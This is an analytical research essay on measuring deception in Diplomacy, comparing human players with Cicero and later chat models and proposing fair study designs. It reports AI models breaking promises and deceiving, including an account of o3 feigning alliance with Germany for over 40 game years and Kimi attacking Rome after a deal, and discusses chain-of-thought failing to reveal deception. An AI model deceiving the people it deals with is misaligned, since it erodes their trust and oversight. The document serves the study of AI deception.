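After correction for labelling errors, the human lie rate is about three times Cicero's, up from twice. Lies are so rare here that a false-positive rate of 0.40 per cent would account for about 28 of Cicero's 53 flagged messages and 9 of the humans' 35. Lee and colleagues show that uncorrected rates are too high for rare events and too low for common ones. With these error rates, the dividing line is about 1.4 per cent. The human rate is just above it and Cicero's is below, so the correction raises the human rate slightly and lowers Cicero's.

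Correcting for labelling errors also separates the rates per player-game, which were nearly equal before. Cicero sent so many messages that about 81 of its 130 flags would be false alarms, compared with 29 of the humans' 98. The corrected rates are 1.40 lies per player-game for humans and 0.70 for Cicero.

These corrected rates estimate how many messages the experts would have called lies, which may be fewer than the number of commitments that players broke. Some of the 19 "false alarms" could be broken commitments that the experts attributed to an honest change of mind. A count of all broken commitments, whatever the reason, should still include those.

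### If the software makes more mistakes with humans

The correction above uses the same error rates for humans and Cicero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that doing this can reverse a comparison. In one test, language models graded two other models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind with one grader and 22 points behind with the other. Both confidence intervals excluded the true difference.

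The move parser may misread humans and Cicero at different rates, but it's unclear which it misreads more. It has trouble with short replies, which humans probably write more often because they have ten minutes to negotiate with six opponents. Cicero may also name moves more often in its promises, because it writes from a list of planned orders. If so, the parser would wrongly flag humans as lying more often. But it was trained only on human messages, so it could do worse on Cicero's.

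A small difference in false-positive rates would close the gap. If the rate were 1.2 per cent for human messages and stayed at 0.40 per cent for Cicero's, the corrected lie rates would be equal. Fiedler recommends checking whether recall minus the false-positive rate differs between sources. Here it would differ by less than one percentage point, which is too little to detect with 28 known lies. Unequal recall could also close the gap, but the difference would have to be much larger, with the software catching only 23 per cent of Cicero's lies and 71 per cent of humans'.

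The published counts may limit how unevenly the false alarms could be split between Cicero and humans. The experts also labelled 1,611 messages sent by humans and judged 16 to be lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues don't say whether the 1,611 are among the 4,792 messages used to check the software. If they are, Cicero sent the other 3,181, and the 19 false alarms must be divided between the two groups. The table shows the corrected rates for messages to humans under different splits, with the same recall for both groups.

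| False alarms from humans | False alarms from Cicero | Corrected human rate | Corrected Cicero rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 | 1.63% | 0.49% |
| 10 | 9 | 1.29% | 0.67% |
| 15 | 4 | 0.85% | 0.89% |
| 19 | 0 | 0.49% | 1.07% |

Equal error rates would produce roughly the result in the first row. The gap closes if about 15 of the 19 false alarms come from humans, and if all 19 do, Cicero has the higher lie rate.

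The second row fits the other counts best. At the rate for all 24 games, the software would have flagged about 21 of the 1,611 human messages. If it caught 71 per cent of the 16 human lies, 11 of those flags were correct and about 10 were false alarms. Humans would then have lied nearly twice as often as Cicero, which is close to the uncorrected result.

If the samples do overlap, the experts' labels also allow a comparison without the software. The experts judged 16 of 1,611 human messages (0.99 per cent) and 12 of 3,181 Cicero messages (0.38 per cent) to be lies. If every message were independent and humans and Cicero lied equally often, a split that uneven would happen by chance between 1 and 2 per cent of the time. This is probably the best evidence in the study that humans told more lies per message, at least of the kind that experts recognise, but it rests on 28 messages judged to be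 lies and an assumption about the sample.

### Few lies and repeated players

With only 28 known lies, the software's true recall could be from about 53 to 85 per cent. The false-positive rate, which could be between 0.24 and 0.62 per cent, matters more for the comparison. Even if that rate is the same for humans and Cicero, the corrected human lie rate could be from 2.5 to 6.6 times Cicero's.

At the top of that range, Cicero's corrected rate for messages to other copies of itself would be negative, because the software flagged only 0.58 per cent of them. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports the same problem with correcting how often language models recommended items that weren't in a catalogue. For one dataset, the estimate of the false-positive rate came from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

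Those ranges also count every message as separate evidence, which overstates how much evidence there is. A player who decides once to betray an ally may repeat the same false promise in several messages. Some players also break their word much more than others.

Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, gives the formula as

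design effect = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

where *n* is the average number of messages per player and ρ is how strongly messages from the same player resemble each other, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for identical. Margins of error grow with the square root of the design effect.

If messages were independent, the gap between 1.54 and 0.76 per cent would be 2.8 standard errors, above the usual threshold of 1.96. But the gap would fall below that threshold if clustering made the standard error 1.4 times as large. Humans sent each other an average of 33 messages per player-game, and each copy of Cicero sent humans 70, so a ρ of 0.03 would be enough to do this. Among the human players, ρ would be about that high if a third of them broke commitments in 4 per cent of their messages and the rest never did. Differences that large between Diplomacy players would not be surprising.

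Clustering often has a bigger effect than that. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that it made the standard error 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times as large on three language-model tests with related questions. The gap in broken commitments would remain statistically significant only if the standard error were 1.1 times as large.

Lies clearly cluster in the 2020 games. The lie rate was 8.4 per cent in the test games and 4.5 per cent in the training games, a gap that would be eight standard errors if the messages were independent. The University of Maryland hosts data listing the sender, game and label for every message, so anyone could estimate ρ for self-labelled lies. The value for broken commitments could differ.

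Standard adjustments for clustering are also unreliable with only 24 games. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that they need about 50 clusters. The experts' labels cover even fewer games. Wongkamjan and colleagues compared them with the players' labels on a sample from four games. The software's error rates may come from the same four games, since 4,792 messages is about what four games would produce.

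A better method would resample whole games. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a method like this on 82 scientific papers to study how similar different reviewers' comments were. It drew papers at random with replacement, redrew the classifier's error rates to reflect their uncertainty, applied the Rogan-Gladen correction, and repeated this 10,000 times. Doing the same for Cicero would require the counts for each game, and allowing error rates to differ between types of sender would require the experts' labels for each type.

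The results based on players' own labels are much more reliable than the difference in broken commitments. Humans admitted to more lies per message when writing to Cicero, and this finding would hold even if the standard error were four times as large. They also suspected Cicero more than they suspected each other, which would hold with a standard error five times as large. Neither finding depends on the parser. Humans probably did break more commitments per message than Cicero in these games, since the software and the experts agree on the direction of the difference. But we can't conclude from the counts that humans did so twice as often, or that they broke more promises over a whole game.

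## Do later language-model players break their word more often than people?

The published figures don't show whether later language models break their word more often than people, because they come from games without any human players. Duffy and colleagues found that four chat models broke between 35 and 51 per cent of their promises in Diplomacy, while human players in the 2020 study marked about 5 per cent of their messages as lies. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of promises and the other a share of messages, and different labellers produced them. Some of the models' broken promises were also probably just bad play.

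### Tracking France's promises

The four models were Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, Kimi K2 from Moonshot AI, Qwen3 from Alibaba and Mistral-Small from Mistral AI. All came out in 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. Each played France in eight games. Language models also played the other six powers. Most of these were Mistral-Small or Devstral-Small, which are small enough to run on a home computer.

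The games could last until 1925, or 50 movement turns, compared with 14 in most of the 2024 games with people. The models exchanged three rounds of messages before each set of orders, all writing at the same time in each round.

Two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, acted as LLM judges:

1. The first judge read France's messages, picked out the promises and sorted them into four types: defence (non-aggression pacts and offers of protection), offence (joint attacks), neutrality (staying out of a conflict) and support (backing another player's units). It also gave each promise a confidence score.
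2. If the judge found several possible promises, the researchers kept only the one with the highest score.
3. The second judge compared that promise with France's next orders and decided whether France had kept it.

The betrayal rate is the number of broken promises divided by the number of promises tracked. The table shows the rate for each type of promise, with that type's share of the model's promises in brackets. Duffy and colleagues give overall rates only for Gemini and Kimi, so the overall rates for the other two models are calculated from the breakdown by type.

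| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Offence | Support | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% (14.7%) | 10.4% (41.8%) | 59.8% (25.2%) | 65.8% (18.3%) | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% (7.9%) | 25.3% (48.8%) | 62.3% (25.6%) | 74.4% (17.7%) | about 44% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% (27.8%) | 23.2% (31.9%) | 78.1% (5.4%) | 76.0% (35.0%) | about 46% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% (13.3%) | 29.9% (30.4%) | 61.6% (47.9%) | 71.8% (8.4%) | 51.2% |

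Gemini broke the smallest share of promises of every type. Kimi's overall rate is the highest partly because nearly half of its promises were about joint attacks, a type of promise that every model broke often. If all four models had made Gemini's mix of promises and each had still broken each type at its own rate, Kimi and Mistral-Small would have had almost the same overall rate, about 48 per cent.

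Duffy and colleagues call this analysis preliminary. They don't say how many promises they tracked or give margins of error, and eight games per model is a small sample. Kimi's rate was similar from game to game, but the other three models' rates varied more.

### What counted as a promise

The first judge's instructions, which Duffy and colleagues print in their appendix, define promises broadly. They include "I will" and "I won't", but also "Let's", "We should" and offers of the form "If you do this, I'll do that".

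A suggestion doesn't commit anyone until the other player agrees to it. Suppose France writes to England in the third round, "Let's take Belgium together." England can't answer before the orders are due, and its third-round message says its fleet is going to Norway, so France drops the idea. The first judge could still record a promise of a joint attack, and the second could record it as broken, although France deceived nobody. Wongkamjan and colleagues' definition avoids this problem because it counts a proposal as a promise only for a player who accepts it.

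Conditional offers are similarly hard to judge. The second judge had to decide whether a promise was kept from "the sender's subsequent actions", but France's orders alone don't show whether the other player met the condition. The paper doesn't give a separate rate for specific promises, though Duffy and colleagues could have reported one because they had the first judge mark each promise as conditional, specific or general.

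The method also misses some betrayals, because it checks each promise only against the next set of orders. In one game, Kimi, playing France, ordered Italy to pull back two armies or face "a French boot on your throat". In return, it offered to move an army to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps. Italy did everything Kimi asked, but three turns later Kimi moved the army from Tuscany into Rome. The judge would presumably have scored the promise about Tuscany as kept.

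### How far the judges can be trusted

To check the judging, Duffy and colleagues ran GPT-4o on 50 messages at three temperatures, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's answers. The three runs agreed 84 per cent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. This shows only that GPT-4o's labels were fairly consistent, although the paper presents it as validation of the method. If GPT-4o habitually mistook suggestions for promises, it would probably do so at every temperature. The paper reports no comparison with human labels. The check also seems to have covered finding promises in messages, not deciding whether France had kept them.

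Random errors matter less here than they did for Cicero, because the judges found so many broken promises. If the second judge misjudged 16 per cent of kept promises and the same share of broken ones, the Rogan-Gladen correction would lower Gemini's rate of broken promises from 35.2 to 28 per cent and raise Kimi's from 51.2 to 52 per cent. The correction doesn't account for any mistakes the first judge made about what counts as a promise.

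### Putting the rates beside human ones

The different denominators could explain the whole apparent gap between models and people. Suppose France sends ten messages a turn and the judge tracks one promise from them. If the model breaks 35 to 51 per cent of those promises, the broken ones make up 3.5 to 5.1 per cent of its messages, which is about how often human players say they are lying. This is only an illustration, because the paper doesn't report how many messages France sent. The researchers have released data from their games, so someone could probably work out the real figure.

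Converting the human rates into per-promise rates is just as uncertain. People in the 2024 games broke an estimated one promise in six, very roughly, and the models' rates are two to three times as high. But the 2024 software looked for definite moves, while GPT-4o also counted suggestions and general pledges, so the difference may come from how a promise was defined.

The labels also differ. GPT-4o would count a promise that a model made honestly but later broke, while the human players' own labels would not count such a promise.

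The models also had instructions that the human players did not. Duffy and colleagues describe their benchmark prompts as minimal, but the standard prompt told each model to "Expand aggressively" and avoid leaving units in place. According to Duffy's article for Every, *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, a more aggressive prompt turned OpenAI's GPT-5 from a "patsy" into a strong contender. The published results don't show whether such prompts also make models break more promises.

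A model's betrayal rate may also depend on its opponents. Kimi was not ruthless when it played Turkey against o3, a stronger OpenAI model playing Russia. It gave up Constantinople, which it could have defended, in return for a ceasefire, and Russia then went after Ankara. In 1905, as Russia eliminated Turkey, Kimi was still passing on information about Italy. One game doesn't establish a pattern, but it's a reason to doubt that a betrayal rate measured mostly against small models would stay the same against people.

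### Betrayal or bad play?

All four models broke most of their promises to attack or give support, and far fewer of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood the strategic drawbacks of their promises, keeping the easy ones and breaking those that would have limited their freedom. But players who were bad at Diplomacy would produce much the same pattern even if they meant to keep every promise.

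A promise to support another player is hard for a language model to carry out. The model has to name its own unit, its ally's unit and the ally's destination in the correct notation. The baseline prompt listed the moves available to the model's units and the ways they could support each other, but the model had to work out from the map how they could support other players' units. Duffy and colleagues report that general-purpose models rarely ordered supports and that those they did order were frequently invalid.

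Rejected orders could explain many of the support promises that models broke, even though the engine rejected only 6 to 14 per cent of all orders in the benchmark games and models broke 66 to 76 per cent of these promises. The rejections could be concentrated in support orders. If a tenth of all orders were supports and the engine rejected half of those, they would add only five percentage points to the overall rejection rate, but half of the promised supports could fail even if the model tried to give every one. The paper doesn't report rejection rates by type of order for the tracked games, so the real effect could be larger or smaller.

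Models could also lose track of their promises. After negotiating, each model wrote itself a summary, because it would not see the full negotiation log when writing its orders. If the summary left out a promise, the model might not write orders that kept it. Smaller models also tended to order units to hold, which kept those units from joining attacks. Mistral-Small gave hold orders 58.9 per cent of the time before the researchers improved its prompt.

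These weaknesses were worse in early versions of the project. Every's *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work* (2025) reports that the models at first took random actions, many of them against the rules. Their play improved after the team replaced long tables of game data with a plain-text description of the board.

Mistakes are more likely to break some kinds of promise than others. When the engine rejects an order and a retry fails, the unit holds, which breaks a promise to attack but keeps a promise to stay away. A model can also keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, especially one about a distant part of the map. Promises of offence and support make up between two-thirds and four-fifths of each model's broken promises, so mistakes could have raised the overall rates considerably.

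The differences between models are also consistent with some broken promises being bad play and others betrayal. Mistral-Small, the weakest of the four models in the benchmark, broke a larger share of its promises to attack or give support than any other model. Kimi, the strongest, broke the largest share of its promises of defence and neutrality. We would expect this if weak players often failed to deliver the help they had offered and strong ones attacked their neighbours on purpose, but four models are too few to be confident of that.

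Bad play doesn't explain the broken neutrality promises well. To break one, a model usually has to give a valid order that sends a unit somewhere it said it wouldn't or supports someone else's attack. The models broke 10 to 30 per cent of these promises. Some of those cases may be forgotten promises or errors by the judge, but the broken neutrality promises are better evidence of betrayal than the overall rates. Kimi's attack on Rome was certainly deliberate. Kimi wrote in its private diary that the move would disrupt Italy's southern holdings and prepare for further expansion. The entry doesn't show whether Kimi was already planning the attack when it made the deal.

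The diaries could help to separate betrayals from mistakes. In each summary, the researchers asked the model which moves it had agreed to and whether it intended to carry them out. The answers are the closest thing in these games to self-labelled lies. A betrayal was deliberate if the model wrote that it would break an agreement and then did so, whereas a model that planned to give promised support but had its order rejected by the engine had made a mistake. Asking the question every turn might encourage some models to consider breaking their word, much as the "lie" button may have affected human players.

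Duffy and colleagues don't report comparing these answers with the promises, but they had the second judge sort broken promises into four groups: broken under pressure, opportunistic, strategic and "chaotic", meaning broken for no apparent reason. The size of the chaotic group would roughly show how many promises were broken by mistake, but the paper doesn't report it.

### Was o3 a schemer and Claude a pacifist?

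The project's best-known claims are about models whose promises Duffy and colleagues did not track. Every, a media company where Duffy worked, launched the game in June 2025 with a live stream and 18 models. In the launch article on Every's *AI Diplomacy* page, Duffy describes watching o3 "scheme and manipulate other models" and says that Anthropic's Claude models often chose peace over victory.

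Every's newsletter about the launch, *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?*, describes a game in which o3, playing Italy, told Germany for more than 40 game years that they were allies while secretly working towards Germany's downfall. In another sequence, o3 led a coalition against Germany, secretly protected Germany from elimination, and then won the game. The Claude models kept cooperating even when this meant certain defeat.

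An invalid order can't explain a double game like o3's, so these stories show that a chat model without special training can keep up a deception for a long time. But Every chose them as highlights from "dozens of games", and they don't show how often o3 lied in the others. Firstpost, a news site, reported that OpenAI's model was the overwhelming winner across 15 runs, though that doesn't measure how often it lied. There appears to be no published lie count or betrayal rate for either o3 or Claude.

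The published measurements fit the claim about Claude better than the one about o3. After each round of negotiation, models rated every other player on a scale from enemy to ally. Duffy and colleagues found that models generally rated others as more hostile as they gained supply centres, with Claude Opus 4 as the exception. These ratings don't measure whether a player keeps its word, since it can rate its neighbours as friends and still break promises to them.

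Other players kept rating o3 favourably even when it had a large army, which could reflect either honesty or skilled deception. Duffy and colleagues suspected that good relations might make a model reluctant to take its allies' territory, so they also ran games without messages. In those games, o3 beat Kimi by 3.1 points on a score that combines survival, supply centres and speed of winning (p = 0.021). With messages, its lead was 0.65 points (p = 0.79).

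The researchers conclude that o3 did better when it was not "constrained by negotiated obligations". If so, o3 often kept its deals in these games even though doing so hurt its results, which doesn't fit the launch article's picture of o3 as a schemer. But the evidence is indirect, because the researchers didn't check whether o3 kept its promises. Messages could also have helped Kimi more than they helped o3, even if o3 never held back to honor a deal.

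### Models and people in the same situations

One later study compares models with people in the same Diplomacy positions, but it measures negotiating style. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) took 1,000 negotiation phases from human games on webDiplomacy. In each, a language model took over from one player and answered the other player's latest message. The study used three fairly small models: Llama 3.1 8B, a version of Llama trained to reason like DeepSeek's R1, and Mistral's 24-billion-parameter Magistral.

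An LLM judge then marked which of eight tactics each message used: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, complimenting, reassuring, and expressing personal thoughts. The researchers divided these marks by the number of sentences and averaged them over all the phases. This gave eight numbers for each model, *m*₁ to *m*₈, and eight for the human players, *h*₁ to *h*₈. One of their measures of the gap was the ordinary distance between the two sets:

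distance = √((*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + … + (*m*₈ − *h*₈)²)

Magistral came closest to the human players. The reasoning version of Llama differed from them most, particularly in how it discussed moves and shared information. All three models poorly matched the way people offered reassurance and personal thoughts. Training the models on 18,420 messages from players who went on to gain supply centres narrowed the gap. Li and colleagues didn't select those messages for honesty, so the training could also have taught the models successful lies.

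The models only wrote replies and never gave orders, so they could not keep or break promises. The differences in style still matter for lie rates, because a model that discusses moves more or less often than people do will make more or fewer checkable promises per message. Its lie rate per message will then differ from theirs even if it is equally reliable.

Li and colleagues also tested their judge more thoroughly than Duffy and colleagues did. Three of the researchers labelled 128 messages by hand, and the team tested several models and prompts against those labels. Clear instructions and examples greatly improved agreement. The judge was good at recognising apologies and compliments but worse at recognising personal thoughts. Nobody has yet published a similar check of an LLM judge on promises in Diplomacy.

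### Newer models

The paper by Duffy and colleagues was published in March 2026 in the proceedings of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference, but its models are from 2025 or earlier. Some newer models have since played the game. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena*, an undated ranking that scores only how well models play, puts Gemini 3 Pro first of 15 with 60 per cent, just ahead of o3, and Claude Opus 4.5 fourth.

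Research on broken promises by newer models has mostly used simpler games. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *When Agents Lie*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, records what a model privately intends before it makes a public announcement. Neither paper gives a rate for Diplomacy.

A limited search found no 2026 studies in which people played Diplomacy with current chat models or labelled those models' messages, though such a study may exist. When someone on Product Hunt, a website for launching new products, asked how the models would do against a human player, a member of the Every team replied that they would try to launch that next.

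## What does a fair comparison require?

A fair comparison would put people and AI players in the same games, give them the same instructions and check their promises in the same way. No published study does all of this. Most of the work only takes careful organisation, but it is hard to find out what a player was planning when it made a promise, especially if the player is a general language model.

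### Setting up the games

The simplest design puts one AI player and six people in each game and assigns countries at random. The AI faces six people, and each person faces five people and the AI, so all seven players have nearly the same opponents.

A player's honesty can depend heavily on its opponents. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues had language models announce their moves in simple games and then choose what to do. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, groups made up only of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 broke 90 to 100 per cent of their announcements in every round. When GPT-5.2 played alongside Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, both models broke about 90 per cent of their announcements in the first round and none by the fourth.

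Assigning countries at random keeps the effects of a weak position from being mistaken for a player's dishonesty. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that in the 2024 games, people played France 14 times and England only five.

Players also need equal chances to talk. A program can write to six opponents in the time a person takes to write to one, which affects any lie rate calculated per message or per game. A cap on messages per turn would limit this difference, as would fixed rounds of messages like those Duffy and colleagues used.

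Human and AI players should read the same instructions about lying. The prompt in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) tells models that their messages "are not binding commitments" and that points are the only measure of their performance. If a model reads that and a person hears only that researchers are studying deception, any difference in how often they lie could come from the instructions. Incentives are harder to match, because researchers can pay people for supply centres but can only instruct a model to pursue them. They could vary the stated reward for both and see whether either becomes more or less honest.

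Finally, researchers have to control what players know about the bot, since people in 2024 admitted to more lies when writing to Cicero. They could tell everyone that any game may include a bot, leave it out of some games, and ask players after each turn which opponents they suspect of being bots. The games without a bot would give a baseline lie rate for people who had heard the same warning.

### Choosing the people

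In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out what AI developers should report when they test models for dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. They say a report that compares a model with people should describe who the people were, how the researchers recruited them and got them to perform well, and how their test differed from the model's. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) recommends that researchers give people exactly the same questions and wording as the model, and that they not treat one group of people as representative of humanity.

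These rules carry over to Diplomacy fairly easily. A study should report each person's rating and number of past games, so that readers can tell whether "humans" means beginners or tournament players. It should also report whether opponents could recognise these players.

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), which is about language tests, recommends training people properly and paying them enough to try hard. This advice fits lie rates less well. On a language test, more effort should produce a better score, so the best human score is a sensible baseline. But Diplomacy has no "best" lie rate, and strong players may lie at a different rate from weak ones, so a study needs at least two human groups, one about as strong as the AI and one of ordinary club players.

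### Labelling and counting promises

Labellers who know that a program wrote a message may judge it more harshly, so the study should hide the author. Removing names isn't enough if the program has a recognisable style. The researchers could instead split the work between two groups:

1. The first group reads the messages without seeing any orders. It lists each promise in a standard form, such as "fleet in Skagerrak to Sweden, this turn, if England supports it".
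2. The second group compares that list with the orders without seeing the messages.

The second group has no writing style to recognise, but the first group might still recognise which messages the program wrote. The researchers should therefore ask people in the first group to guess who wrote each message, and check whether their guesses affect how many promises they find.

The second group also needs more options than "kept" and "broken". A player might openly withdraw a promise, the other side might not meet the promise's condition, or the player might try to keep the promise but write an invalid order. Recording these cases separately prevents bad play from counting as betrayal.

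Software could do some of this work, but people would have to check its results on human and AI messages separately. They would need about 1,900 hand-checked honest messages from each group to tell a false-positive rate of 1.2 per cent from one of 0.4 per cent, a difference big enough to erase the 2024 gap.

The researchers should report broken promises per message, per promise and per player-game. They should name their main measure before seeing any results, so that they can't pick the one that makes the best headline. In their standard, McCaslin and colleagues similarly ask whether a report states what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong, and whether its authors registered this in advance.

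It would also help to know how tempting each promise was to break. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* counts how often models broke a promise when they stood to gain from it. On average, they broke their promise in 72.9 per cent of cases where they could benefit without hurting the group, but in only 38.4 per cent of cases where they could benefit at the group's expense. In Diplomacy, a program like Cicero's planner could estimate what a player would gain by breaking each promise. Researchers could then compare people and AI players on equally tempting promises, which would help if one side was losing more often. The estimates would be imperfect, since a person may not notice a gain that the program calculates.

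### Finding out what a player was planning

To tell a change of plan from a promise that was false from the start, you need to know what orders the player would have given if the turn had ended when it sent the message. If those orders don't include the promised move, the promise was false when made. If they include it but the final orders don't, the player changed its mind, and you still need to check whether it told anyone.

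This question makes sense for a person, for Cicero and for a language model, but the evidence comes from a different place for each.

People can type in their orders, but the 2024 study had them do so once a turn, before negotiating, which is too early. They would need to update their orders before and after each message. That is a lot of work in a ten-minute turn, so the software could prompt them only after messages that seem to contain a promise, and only about the unit in that promise.

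People might also type in orders they don't mean. One remedy would be to end each turn at a random moment and carry out whatever orders are entered. A player planning to attack Norway would have to keep that attack entered while promising to go to Sweden, or risk the turn ending without it. This would change the game a little, and the AI would have to play under the same rule.

Cicero is the easiest case because its software can log the planned orders each message is based on. The log wouldn't help with promises about later turns, which Cicero's planner doesn't cover, so the study would have to exclude those promises for both Cicero and people or count them separately.

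A general language model has no such log. It may write private reasoning before it acts, but this is weak evidence of what drives its choice, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*). If researchers rely on it for their labels, they will mark as honest any deception the model didn't write down.

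*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* shows how much this could matter. GPT-5-mini departed from its announced move in two-thirds of cases. A review of its reasoning by GPT-5.1 found no mention of the announcement in 83 per cent of those departures. This doesn't show whether GPT-5-mini ignored the announcement or took it into account without writing so.

Researchers can test more directly whether a promise was false when a language model made it. They can copy the model's conversation at the moment it sends the promise, immediately ask the copy for its orders, and repeat this 20 times. If 18 copies send the fleet to Norway after the model promised to send it to Sweden, the promise was probably false when the model made it. If the copies split evenly, the model probably had no settled plan. The test doesn't require the model to describe its own motives, and it doesn't affect the original game.

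This still isn't quite the same as a person's typed orders. Many models reason before giving orders, so a copy might think of the attack on Norway only when asked for its orders. The promise would then be careless rather than a lie. People make careless promises too, but you can't copy a person to find out how often.

### Did the player mean to mislead?

A promise that contradicts a player's plan doesn't show that the player was trying to change what somebody believed. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be manipulating its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. To tell which, they suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is obviously sceptical.

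Researchers could run a similar test in Diplomacy. In one version of a position, England will help Germany only if Germany promises to go to Sweden. In the other, England has already said it will help no matter what Germany does. If a model playing Germany plans to attack Norway and makes the false promise only in the first version, it is probably doing so to get England's help. The test is useful only for promises that contradict the player's plan, because honest players also make promises to get help. It works on people too, as long as different people see each version.

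*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways to gather evidence of strategic deception in language models: changing the incentives, reading the model's reasoning, comparing its words with its actions, and examining its internal workings. Changing incentives and comparing words with actions are the most useful for a comparison with people, because they work in much the same way on models and humans. Examining a model's internal workings could reveal a good deal about the model, but there is no matching measurement for a person in an online Diplomacy game.

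Another approach is to make the choice to deceive part of the game. In *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026), players secretly choose before each mission whether to cooperate or sabotage it. This gives a clear record of intent, which would mean the same thing for people and models, although the paper's experiments covered 12 language models. Diplomacy players make no such choice and can drift from loyalty to betrayal over several turns. Asking them to declare a side would change the game considerably.

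A model may also be playing a part. When Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from an honesty test in which it was a secret service agent hiding a security breach, it answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice. They doubt it believed the situation was real. Olson and colleagues raise the related objection that models playing Diplomacy may be imitating familiar game behaviour or strategies from online guides. This is a good reason not to assume that a model would lie as often at work as it does in Diplomacy. It matters less for comparing players within Diplomacy, because people are also playing a role and have often read the same guides.

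### What two studies of simpler games found

Two 2026 studies partly separate what a model plans, says and does. Both use six well-known games from economics and include no human players.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* separates only the announcement from the action. It tells each model what it has supposedly announced and what the others have announced, then asks for its actual move. It tests nine models in groups of three, four and five players. How often they departed from the announcement ranged from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

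The researchers chose the announcements, so every model faced the same situations and the models are easy to compare. But a model that doesn't follow an announcement it didn't choose isn't breaking its word in the ordinary sense. A person handed a card reading "you promised to volunteer" might not feel bound by it.

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five over ten rounds. In each round, a model first wrote a private plan for what it would do and say. It then made its own public announcement, saw everyone else's, and chose its action.

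They call a broken announcement premeditated if the private plan already differed from it:

premeditation rate = broken announcements that already contradicted the plan / all broken announcements

*The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis covering both studies, gives the full results for groups in which all five players were the same model. Each cell in the table shows the share of announcements that players broke, with the premeditation rate in brackets.

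| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 96.7% (99.9%) | 26.7% (98.1%) | 98.4% (99.8%) |
| El Farol bar | 49.3% (32.3%) | 36.6% (73.8%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29.2% (4.5%) | 61.9% (44.4%) | 65.7% (87.0%) |
| Tragedy of the commons | 74.2% (54.2%) | 53.8% (89.2%) | 10.2% (27.7%) |
| Public goods | 25.5% (92.2%) | 19.8% (91.9%) | 87.6% (94.6%) |
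| Weakest link | 15.3% (75.8%) | 0% | 25.0% (75.2%) |

How often a model breaks its word depends on the game, so a rate measured in Diplomacy would apply only to Diplomacy. Claude always did what it announced in the weakest link game, where everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort, but usually didn't in the volunteer's dilemma, where one player has to make a sacrifice or everybody loses.

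We can use the private plans to distinguish cases that look the same from the actions alone. When GPT-5.2 broke its announcements in the volunteer's dilemma, it had rarely planned to. Shi suggests that it sincerely offered to volunteer, then backed out when it saw that others had offered too. Germany changes its mind in the same way when it agrees to go to Sweden and later goes to Denmark.

A planned false announcement can also be harmless. In the diner's dilemma, five people split a bill equally. A cheap meal is worth $5 and costs $2, and an expensive one is worth $10 and costs $8. Each diner comes out $3 ahead if everyone orders the cheap meal, but only $2 ahead if everyone orders the expensive one. Any one diner still gains by switching to the expensive meal, because the others pay most of the extra $6. GPT-5.2 and Llama both broke nearly all their announcements, but GPT-5.2 announced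 the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one, while Llama did the reverse, which left the whole group better off.

The planning stage may encourage deception. The prompt has the model state separately what it will do and what it will say, which suggests that the two could differ. The model also sees its plan again before it speaks and before it acts. Shi writes that "when the protocol provides a stage for planning deception, agents use it". To measure this effect, researchers could leave the planning stage out of half the games.

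### Adding people and moving to Diplomacy

People could easily play these simple games too. They could read the same rules, write the same private plans and receive their points as money. They should also play all ten rounds, because behaviour can change quickly. Groups of Claude models broke every announcement in the first round of the diner's dilemma but only 6 per cent in the second, so a one-round comparison with people could give the opposite result to a ten-round one.

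A study of Diplomacy would need bigger changes. A player orders several units, makes different promises to different people, and can revise a plan after every reply. Recording one plan and one announcement per turn would miss most of this, so the study would have to record the player's plan each time they make a promise.

A fair comparison would also need a different rule for premeditation. Suppose Germany plans to attack Norway, promises to go to Sweden and ends up in Denmark. Shi and colleagues say they don't count this case as premeditated, because the action matches neither the plan nor the announcement, although their formula would include it. The problem can't come up when there are only two possible actions, but it would come up often in Diplomacy. It seems better to call the promise false when made, whatever Germany did afterwards.

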